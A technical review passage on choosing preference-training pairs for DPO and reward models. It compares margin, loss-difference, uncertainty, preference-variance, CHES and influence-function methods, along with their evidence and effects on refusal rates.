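| Random selection | 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected by a reward model | 64% | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Middle reward margins | 80% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Middle LossDiff | 80% | 84.4% | 68.1% |
| Middle on both scores | 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs dropped by the combined rule | 36% | 61.2% | 58.3% |
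| Validation pairs, unselected | 25% | 73.3% | 67.8% |

The combined rule beat a random selection of equal size by 11.2 points for Llama and 7.4 for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.58% over full-data training across all their models, but this is a relative gain. The absolute gain, averaged over three benchmarks, is 9.4 percentage points for Llama and 6.2 for Qwen. One of the benchmarks has only 80 prompts, so its win rates have standard errors of about 5 points.

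Selecting pairs by reward margin alone barely helped either 8B model. It worked better on three Pythia models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, beating full-data training by 5 to 11 points on average. But Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of the Pythia models and used LoRA for the 8B models, and different models judged the two groups' answers, so model size may not explain the difference.

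The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much results vary without any selection. The 12,227 validation pairs are an ordinary sample of the same dataset, yet Qwen scored 4 points higher after training on them than after training on four times as many pairs from the training set. Zhang and colleagues also chose the 10% cut-offs after comparing several values on the benchmarks, an advantage that random selection did not have. The true gains may be a few points smaller than those in the table.

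The dropped pairs are the most convincing evidence that the combined rule identifies a real difference between pairs. Training on them produced much worse models, and a shortage of data can't explain this because there were about 17,600 of them, more than in the validation set. Zhang and colleagues also compared the combined rule with selection by the actual gradient inner products on the smallest Pythia model. The two did about as well, with AlpacaEval win rates of 85.2% for the combined rule and 86.2% for the inner products, compared with 73.5% for all the data.

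The rule also worked when 40% of the validation labels were flipped, with win rates of 80.4% for Llama and 68.4% for Qwen. At the start of DPO, random flips at that rate shrink the expected validation gradient to about a fifth of its size without reversing its direction, and a ranking depends more on direction than on scale.

### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Zhang and colleagues mainly conclude that the quality of preference data depends on the model. They found that the pairs selected for two Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores, which are the same for every model, raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen's unchanged.

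Even if two models select different pairs, the pairs chosen for one may not harm the other. Training one model on the other's selection is a better test of harm. Gao and colleagues did this by training a 7-billion-parameter model using a difficulty ranking from a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's ranking helped, but slightly less than the larger model's own.

They also found that larger models could use more of the difficult data. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and fitted a curve to the win rates. The best stopping point was after 64% of the data for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model.

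Qi and colleagues argue that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. When they computed margins with models from three families, the selected data produced reward models with similar accuracy, between 74.9% and 75.9%. This doesn't show that the models ranked the pairs similarly, because two different sets of pairs can be equally good. But the consistent learning order that Gao and colleagues found also supports the claim. Much of a pair's difficulty seems to be common to many models, with a smaller part depending on the model's size and family.

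### Why the recommendations conflict

The three retraining studies define their scores with closely related formulas but apply them in different settings.

| Study | Model that supplies the score | When it supplies the score | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Copies of the model to be trained | After DPO on the other half of the data | Easiest 50–60% |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate, already aligned model | After its full preference training | Smallest-margin 10% |
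| Zhang and colleagues | The model to be trained, plus a copy trained on validation data | After one epoch on the same pairs | Middle 64% |

Model capacity is unlikely to explain why Gao's and Qi's teams got conflicting results. Both trained models of about 8 billion parameters, and both used UltraFeedback.

The source of the score probably matters more. A high held-out loss in Gao and colleagues' method means that a model trained on one half of the dataset predicts a label in the other half poorly. The label may be wrong, the difference between the responses may be subtle, or the pair may cover something rare. A small margin from an outside model means that the pair conflicts with that model's earlier training, which may have used different data and standards, so the pair could be ordinary in its own dataset.

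The amount of label noise also matters. Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs are mostly not errors, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the drop in performance. This test can only rule out the case where most of those labels are wrong. If a third were wrong, flipping them all would correct that third and spoil the rest. When they flipped only the labels that a reward model disputed, win rates rose by less than one point. That is better evidence for their view, if the reward model can recognise the errors. But difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than in the cleaner dataset.

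Qi and colleagues compared their method with one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and theirs did better on all four datasets. But they describe the other method as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out loss in their own paper. Qi and colleagues also kept 10% of the data instead of half. The comparison therefore doesn't show which end of the ranking is better.

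Pairs with a small margin seem to be a mix of mislabelled pairs and pairs the model can still learn from. Discarding them helps if most are mislabelled but hurts if the labels are sound. Loss and margin can't separate the two groups, so the most promising rules add outside information, such as the explicit margin that Huang and colleagues use or the validation set that LossDiff uses.

### A safety score, but no safety behaviour

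Only Qi and colleagues report a result specific to safety. They trained reward models on each selection and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs. The smallest-margin 10% beat a random 10% on all four datasets, by 2.5 to 6.6 points, and beat the full data by 1.4 to 4.3 points. The same selection did badly on reasoning pairs. On Skywork, the model trained on it reached 61.4% accuracy on those pairs, against 83.5% for the model trained on the full data.

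This makes pairs with small margins a plausible place to look for safety feedback. But a reward model's accuracy doesn't measure a language model's behaviour, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates for the models they trained.

If the margin measures agreement with the rest of the data, selecting pairs by margin could remove those that teach a less common behavior. Suppose that 5% of a dataset's pairs reward refusals while the rest reward compliance, and that the two kinds pull the model in opposite directions. After an epoch, the refusal pairs would probably have the smallest margins, so keeping the half with the largest margins or cutting the lowest 10% would remove them. If an outside model scored the pairs instead, the result would depend on whether that model had already learned to refuse. If it had, the refusal pairs would have large margins, and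 a rule that keeps only the smallest 10% would discard them. Scores on a benchmark of ordinary questions might not drop in any of these cases.

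## Do uncertainty or response similarity predict a preference pair's effect?

A small reward margin can mean either that the model has yet to learn a preference or that people disagree about it. Research on uncertainty separates the two. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in the model's knowledge that more data would fill. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model is trained on, for instance because annotators are evenly split.

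If the model lacks knowledge, a pair's label supplies some, which is a reason to keep the pair. Disagreement among people can be a reason to drop it, because the label then depends mostly on who happened to answer, and the next annotator's label may push the model the other way.

Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or data, then measuring how much their predictions differ. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses the variance of the ensemble's predicted probabilities. For aleatoric uncertainty, it uses the entropy of a single model's prediction, which is highest when the predicted probability is one half. In this invented example, four reward models predict the probability that an annotator will prefer response A to response B.

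| Four predictions | Average | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The last two columns add up to 0.25 in both rows, which is the variance of a yes-or-no label with an average of 0.5. In the first row, each model gives either response a probability of about 0.5 of being preferred. In the second, each model gives one response a fairly high probability, but the models differ on which one, so a label would help show which models are right.

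Both uncertainty estimates can fail. Reward models built from the same pretrained network and the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. A single model may predict 0.5 because people disagree or because it has learned nothing. In DPO the predicted probability is σ(Δ), where Δ is the margin, so choosing the pairs with probabilities nearest to one half is the same as choosing those with margins nearest to zero.

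### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several human judgements per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs and disagreed about which was better in 39% of them, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, the figure was 24%.

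The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, with some pairs in more than one. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in a response were a cause in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore reflected differences in what people wanted rather than carelessness. In the MultiPref sample, 16% of the pairs involved refusing on safety grounds, and 20% involved a choice between two kinds of refusal.

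Standard reward models' predictions don't reflect this disagreement. Models trained on the majority labels gave about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, and training on every annotator's label separately didn't solve the problem. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one large public reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.76. A predicted probability near one half is therefore a poor way to detect disagreement, and finding contested pairs takes several labels per pair.

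When each pair has several labels, a reward model can learn a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. This made Zhang and colleagues' models better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its model trains on the share of annotators who prefer each response and predicts a mean and a standard deviation.

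Some evidence supports the simpler remedy of dropping unreliable pairs. In simulations with small networks, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that more ambiguous labels lead to worse choices by the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways of cleaning preference data and finds that removing unreliable pairs generally works better than swapping their labels. If both responses contain harmful advice, for example, swapping the label doesn't help because neither label is good.

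But dropping every contested pair isn't neutral when annotators disagree about safety. If half want a refusal and half want an answer, removing the pair makes the model's behavior depend on the rest of the data. The public version of HelpSteer2 already leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trains on it accepts that choice, perhaps without knowing it.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

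Active learning means choosing which examples to label next, usually those the model is least certain about. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule for preferences picks the pair on which an ensemble's predicted labels vary most.

*ActiveDPO* does without an ensemble and calculates uncertainty from gradients. Let d be the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards. This is β(g_w − g_l), the same difference that determines a pair's gradient norm at the first step of DPO. Leaving out a constant, the uncertainty is

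√(dᵀV⁻¹d),

where the matrix V accumulates the gradient differences of pairs the method has already chosen. Dividing by V discounts the directions that those pairs cover. Suppose V is 100 in a well-covered direction and 1 in a new one. A difference of length 10 in the first direction gives an uncertainty of 10/√100 = 1, and a difference of length 2 in the second gives 2. The pair with the smaller gradient is the more uncertain one, so gradient size alone is a poor measure of uncertainty even in a method that derives uncertainty from gradients.

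Recent tests of active learning on preference data have been discouraging. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt in UltraFeedback. An ensemble predicted the quality of each response, a selection rule picked two responses per prompt, and a language model judged which was better. On each resulting dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks of answer quality for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

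| Rule for choosing the two responses | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave about a third as much improvement as choosing pairs at random. For reward models, it gave slightly more improvement than random choice, but Melikidze and colleagues count differences below 0.02 on that benchmark as noise. Their explanation is that large gaps in quality give a clearer training signal than comparisons between similar answers. Another possible reason is that the ensemble's uncertainty reflects what a reward model has yet to learn, which differs from what the model trained with DPO has yet to learn.

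The last row shows again that a pair's value depends on the training method. Pairing a large model's response with a small model's, the method used for nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data, produced the best results for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. None of these scores measures how often a language model refuses harmful requests.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested harmlessness using online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Their active method first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average negative log-probability of the model's own responses, and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They compared it with random selection for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and four judges, with three seeds for each combination.

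On harmlessness, the active method and random choice each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice had the higher rate for all three models, by 3 to 19 points. The active method also took about 20 times as long per round.

Active choice did prevent some breakdowns. When the judge was a reward model built for safety, Gemma 2B lost no benchmark accuracy with active choice, but lost an average of 9.6 points with random choice, with huge variation between seeds. These breakdowns also make harmlessness win rates hard to trust. In one run with the same judge, Gemma 2B ended up giving only empty responses, yet its win rate was still above 70%.

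Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which was based on entropy, a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the model has little left to learn about writing them. The entropy estimate sums log-probabilities over tokens, so prompts with long answers also score higher. The results count against this rule more than against epistemic uncertainty in general.

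### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues introduced preference variance in 2025, and it is easy to confuse with uncertainty. For a prompt x, it is the variance of P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), the probability that response y₁ is better than y₂, over pairs of responses sampled from the model. Guo and colleagues estimated it by sampling five responses per prompt, scoring them with an external reward model, and averaging the squared distance of P from one half.

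The variance is 0.0025 if every comparison comes out at 0.45 or 0.55, and 0.16 if every comparison comes out at 0.1 or 0.9. The maximum is 0.25. A high value therefore means that the reward model clearly distinguishes between the responses. Variance measures spread among responses rather than ignorance, since an ensemble could agree perfectly about a prompt with high variance.

Guo and colleagues prove that the norm of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most

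C × (preference variance)^(1/3),

where C depends on β, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The cube root makes this a loose limit. Reducing the variance from 0.16 to 0.0025, a factor of 64, lowers the ceiling only by a factor of 4. An upper bound also works in one direction only. Low variance implies a small gradient, but high variance doesn't guarantee a large one.

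The theorem also doesn't cover the labelled pairs that DPO trains on. In the proof, both responses are drawn at random from the model and no judge decides which is better, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. The variance in the theorem is calculated from the model's own implicit reward, which is zero for every response at the start of DPO, so the variance and the bound are zero too. That is correct for the average in the proof, because the gradients of the two orders cancel, but the gradients of labelled pairs at that step are generally not zero.

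A second theorem replaces the model's implicit reward with the external reward model's and adds an error term that includes twice the largest disagreement between the two rewards. Preference variance can't exceed 0.25, so the theorem is uninformative once that disagreement exceeds 0.125. At the start of training, a single response with an external score above 0.125 is enough to make the theorem uninformative.

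Guo and colleagues compared training curves for the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest and a random half. The loss fell fastest and the margin grew fastest on the high-variance half. They did not measure gradient norms either. The result is consistent with larger gradients, but it could also mean that these pairs are easier to fit. The chosen and rejected responses were the best and worst of the samples, so high-variance prompts tended to produce pairs with a wide gap in quality.

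In their retraining experiments, using the high-variance half of the data helped modestly. In four combinations of model and dataset, models trained on that half scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on a random half, after correcting for length, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points. They also scored higher than models trained on the half with the largest reward gaps in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

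Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. Its length-corrected win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% after training on the full dataset. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 30.3% and 28.8%, respectively. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from language models. They also report no random 10% for comparison. When Qi, Xu and Jin trained on a random tenth of UltraFeedback, the win rate was within a point of the rate for the full dataset. Much of the apparent efficiency may therefore have nothing to do with variance.

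All these benchmarks measure answer quality. Guo and colleagues illustrate high variance with a request for help hacking a computer, where responses can range from full compliance to refusal. But this variance depends on the model. If a model always complies, its responses may have similar scores and therefore low variance, even though training on a refusal could greatly change its behaviour. If it nearly always refuses, most pairs sampled from it will compare one refusal with another.

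### When training on refusals reduces refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make two safety-trained chat models refuse unsafe requests more often by training them on pairs of this kind. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model wrote two responses and a judge labeled each as a refusal or not. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal and used a reward model to break ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

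DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained no pair in which compliance was preferred to a refusal.

The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable even as the DPO loss improves. Razin and colleagues call this benign if the lost probability shifts to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning.

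They reproduced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a hidden embedding, the vector it has computed from the text so far, and that token's output vector. A higher score makes the token more probable. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the output vectors have only one coordinate, for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" minus "Never" is then +0.5, so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. A step of that size raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers the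 scores of "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The model now favours "No" over "Never" more than before, but it has also become more likely to answer "Yes".

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings of the two responses matter as well. If they are similar, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. Razin and colleagues derived a score from this, called centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

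CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

A high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for this drop, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ > ‖g_w‖², but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients, so it needs only a forward pass through the model.

Unlike the gradient norm at the first step of DPO, CHES depends on which response is chosen. If ‖H⁺‖² is 9, ‖H⁻‖² is 25 and their inner product is 12, the CHES score is 12 − 9 = 3. Swapping the labels changes it to 12 − 25 = −13.

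The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes only the immediate change in probability. It also sets many coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in real models.

Razin and colleagues therefore tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and running DPO on each group separately. In every model they tried, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The pattern was similar on a second dataset.

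Two other similarity measures did not predict displacement in the same test: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. In almost all the groups selected by these measures, the probability of the chosen responses rose. Two responses can share many words without causing displacement, so a similarity measure is useful here only if it is derived from the mechanism that causes displacement.

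A longer rejected response also raises the CHES score, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and more tokens add more of these positive terms. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for the number of tokens, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also raised refusal rates, but keeping more made them fall again.

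Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response, to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues did not include edit distance or a random 5% in this comparison, so the advantage of CHES over other similarity measures is established for displacement but not for refusals.

Keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal might have worked as well as filtering by CHES score, and would be simpler for a developer who already has a judge's labels. The pairs with high scores were mostly those with two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind of pair alone made refusals fall. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist, or where two responses differ in ways that a judge wasn't asked about.

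Pairs of similar refusals probably have small gradient norms, though Razin and colleagues didn't measure the norms. If so, a developer who discarded large-gradient pairs to protect a model's refusals would keep the pairs that reduced refusals in their experiments.

### What later work found

Later studies confirm that displacement is common, and some suggest that a score for single pairs can't capture all of it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses lost probability on test data as well as on training data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changes the probability of related responses in other pairs. A chosen response can therefore lose probability because of training on other pairs, even if its own pair has a low CHES score.

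Displacement also depends on the loss function. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives variants of DPO that should be less prone to it, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that adding an SFT term largely suppresses the fall in the chosen response's probability. So the same pair could do damage under plain DPO but little or none under a variant.

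Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested CHES outside safety. They filtered UltraFeedback by the score and trained a version of Llama 3 8B on what was left. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% with all the data, 8.1% with 90% of it and 6.2% with half. The first difference is small enough to be noise, and they didn't train a model on a random half for comparison, but filtering didn't help. Three changes to the loss meant to reduce displacement lowered the win rate further, to between 4.3% and 4.6%.

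Pang and colleagues also found that responses in pairs with close ratings tended to be farther apart, as measured by a separate embedding model. This suggests that a small margin doesn't mean the responses are similar, although papers on displacement often treat pairs with close scores as near-identical responses. Pang and colleagues suspect that the embedding model is at fault. If it isn't, selecting pairs by margin would be a poor way to find those that cause displacement.

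Scoring UltraFeedback with CHES took 50 minutes on eight GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on it. The score requires only one forward pass over the data, so a more efficient implementation may be possible. For a small dataset, though, it could be just as practical to train the model and test it.

The failure on UltraFeedback is consistent with the refusal experiment because CHES predicts whether the chosen response will lose probability, but the harm depends on where that probability goes. Most ordinary questions have many good answers, so the loss is often harmless. In mathematics few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse. When the chosen response is a refusal, the probability may go to compliant responses.

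CHES can predict this one failure because the failure has a known mechanism, but it doesn't estimate a pair's general influence on behaviour. A developer who wants to protect a model's refusals therefore has good reason to calculate CHES for pairs with unsafe prompts, but little reason to rank a whole dataset by it.

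## How do influence functions estimate an example's effect, and how accurate are they?

CHES predicts one kind of damage, while an influence function estimates how a training example affects any behaviour that has a differentiable loss, such as the loss on a set of refusals. The estimate's sign shows whether the example raises or lowers that loss. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

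### Reweighting one example

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, derive the formula by giving one training example slightly more weight and working out how far the best parameters move. Let R(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has reached its minimum, where the gradient of R is zero. Adding ε times the loss on example d shifts the minimum to a point where

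∇R(θ) + ε∇ℓ(θ; d) = 0.

If the parameters have moved by a small amount δ, the first term has grown from zero to about Hδ, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The second term is about εg. Therefore

δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

This move changes a target loss with gradient h by h·δ. The target loss is low when the model shows the behaviour, so the influence

I(d) = hᵀH⁻¹g

is positive if the example promotes the behaviour. Deleting the example means setting ε to −1/N, which raises the target loss by about I(d)/N. Reversing g reverses the sign of the influence, so the formula can distinguish a pair from its label-swapped version even at the first step of DPO.

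### What the curvature matrix adds

H measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction of parameter space. Where the curvature is high, a small move raises the loss on many other examples, and their gradients counteract the move. Where the curvature is low, one example can change the parameters a lot.

Suppose the curvature is 100 along parameter A and 1 along parameter B, and the target gradient is 1 on both. An example with a gradient of 10 on A has an inner product of 10 with the target, but an influence of 10/100 = 0.1. An example with a gradient of 2 on B has an inner product of 2 and an influence of 2/1 = 2. The first example's inner product is five times as large as the second's, but its influence is one-twentieth as large.

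No one can compute H in full for a large model. With 7 billion parameters it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Researchers instead solve for the single vector H⁻¹h and then take its inner product with each training gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the traditional iterative solvers may need thousands of steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. H can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so most methods add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping.

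### From full curvature to a single forward pass

The simplest approximation drops the curvature. TracIn, published by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, adds up learning rate times ⟨h, g⟩ over several checkpoints, the same first-order sum that LESS starts from. It accounts for the direction of each gradient and when the example appeared in training, and it doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum. But it ignores how the other data limit an example's effect, including any later training that undoes it. It needs one gradient per example at each checkpoint.

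EK-FAC approximates the curvature separately for each layer, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, it treats the inputs and the derivatives at the outputs, which together make up the gradient, as statistically independent. It can then store one matrix for each instead of the layer's full curvature block. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have about 34 million entries in total, while the exact block would have about 280 trillion. EK-FAC then makes an extra pass over the data to correct the amount of curvature along each direction.

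Grosse and colleagues used this approximation to calculate influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters, and matched the accuracy of the older solvers with a small fraction of the computation. They covered only one type of layer, though, and searched only part of the pretraining data. Computing the training gradients still takes a lot of time. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Batching, lower numerical precision and a 160-million-parameter stand-in model reduced that to 7.5 hours.

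Storage is another obstacle when gradients are reused for several targets. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that full gradients for 10,000 examples would take 140 terabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. LESS stores 8,192 numbers per example at each of four checkpoints, which comes to 17.7 gigabytes for about 270,000 examples. Xia and colleagues spent 48 GPU-hours computing these gradients and could then rank the data for a new target in under a minute.

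Randomly projecting gradients to 8,192 numbers adds a typical error of about 1/√8192, or 0.011, to a cosine. A single comparison therefore can't reliably show whether a pair with a true cosine of 0.01 promotes or opposes a behaviour. LESS also ignores curvature and the length of each gradient, and it covers only the small set of added LoRA parameters. Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered its average benchmark score from 49.3 to 47.8, compared with 46.0 for random selection.

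Compressing the gradients can make it practical to use curvature again. With 8,192 dimensions, the curvature matrix has only 67 million entries, and a computer can easily invert it. The TrackStar method estimates such a matrix by averaging the outer products of the compressed gradients. Other methods compress the two factors of each layer's gradient separately, which saves computation because they never build the full gradient.

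The cheapest variants keep only the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. For an SFT example, this gradient is

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where pₜ is the vector of predicted token probabilities at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the final hidden state. A forward pass supplies all three. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, substituted this gradient for the full one in LESS. Extracting it for 197,196 examples took 3.2 GPU-hours instead of 56.2. The same formula would cover a DPO pair if each token had a weight of βσ(−Δ) in the chosen response and −βσ(−Δ) in the rejected one, but they tested SFT, reinforcement learning and the choice of a teacher model, not DPO.

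Using output-layer gradients instead of full gradients changes which examples rank highest. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.52. When each method chose 5,000 examples for Llama 2 7B, the two sets shared only about 360, compared with about 130 expected by chance. But the resulting models' benchmark scores differed by an average of only 1.3 points, and batches from the two selections pushed the model in partly similar directions. Random selection differed from LESSER by only 2.6 points on average, so the benchmarks don't clearly separate the methods. Zhang, Wong and colleagues warn that attributing a behaviour to particular examples may require a closer approximation than choosing a useful training set.

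Using only one layer can also favour sentences that share words over sentences that share meaning. In a small demonstration, Ran and colleagues compared other sentences with "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." The plain output-layer product ranked a sentence about cat food and blanket orders above "Feline dozing on coverlet". Converting the prediction errors into the model's word-embedding space reversed the ranking.

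### Self-influence and the gradient norm

An example's influence on its own loss is its self-influence:

gᵀH⁻¹g.

This would equal the squared gradient norm divided by a constant only if H were the same in every direction. Ranking examples by either would then give the same order.

Squared gradient norm and self-influence can rank examples differently when the curvature varies across parameters. In the two-parameter example above, the gradient of 10 on A has a squared norm of 100 and a self-influence of 100/100 = 1. The gradient of 2 on B has a squared norm of 4 and a self-influence of 4/1 = 4. An example with a large gradient may therefore hardly move the trained model, because the other data strongly constrain the parameters it affects.

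Li and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice. They prove that when H has low rank, meaning that most directions have no curvature, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, which would make self-influence nearly proportional to the squared norm. But the approximation is accurate only along the flat directions, or where the damping is much larger than the curvature. If the curvature along a direction is 100 and λ is 0.1, I/λ is about 1,000 times too large there. Training gradients may well point mostly along curved directions, since those directions affect the loss on many examples.

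Even exact self-influence has no sign with respect to another behaviour. If H is positive definite (curved upwards in every direction), then

|hᵀH⁻¹g| ≤ √(hᵀH⁻¹h) × √(gᵀH⁻¹g).

Self-influence therefore limits an example's influence on any target, just as the gradient norm limits the effect of one training step.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* calculates how a small change in the weight given to each training example would change the final model's target loss. It works backwards through the training steps, reloading the parameters and optimiser state at each one, so it accounts for Adam and for all the training that follows an example. It doesn't need the curvature matrix or the assumption that training has reached a minimum.

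Its predictions can be extremely accurate. The table gives linear datamodeling scores, which compare the predicted and actual results of training on random subsets of the data. None of these experiments used preference pairs.

| Training run | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, instruction fine-tuning, 1% of data removed | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| The same | EK-FAC and TRAK | About 0 |
| 86-million-parameter model from scratch, full run | MAGIC, stabilised | 0.17 and 0.22 |
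| 152-million-parameter model, 100-step windows | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Short windows | Gradient product at one checkpoint | About 0 |

The last three rows come from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on web text and arithmetic. In the full run of 30,518 steps, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for a standard 32-bit number, and 44.7% of the scores became unusable. Clipping the values kept them finite, but the predictions were barely better than chance.

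Preference training may be easier because it is shorter (2,955 updates for the small OLMo 2 model) and starts from a trained network. MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a well-behaved effect on the result, and *MAGIC* reports that a few hundred steps of prior training are enough to achieve this. The high score for Gemma also came from fine-tuning. But in one of Lee and colleagues' settings, a 400-step window with smaller batches scored −0.08, so a DPO experiment might fail.

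For each target, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a target can be any weighted sum of other targets, and still needs only one backward run. The average loss over 120 refusals is one such sum, so one run would score every pair in a dataset for its effect on that average. Separate rankings for many prompts take much more compute. Chen and colleagues reduce this by measuring a few well-chosen combinations and estimating the rest. They tested the method on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

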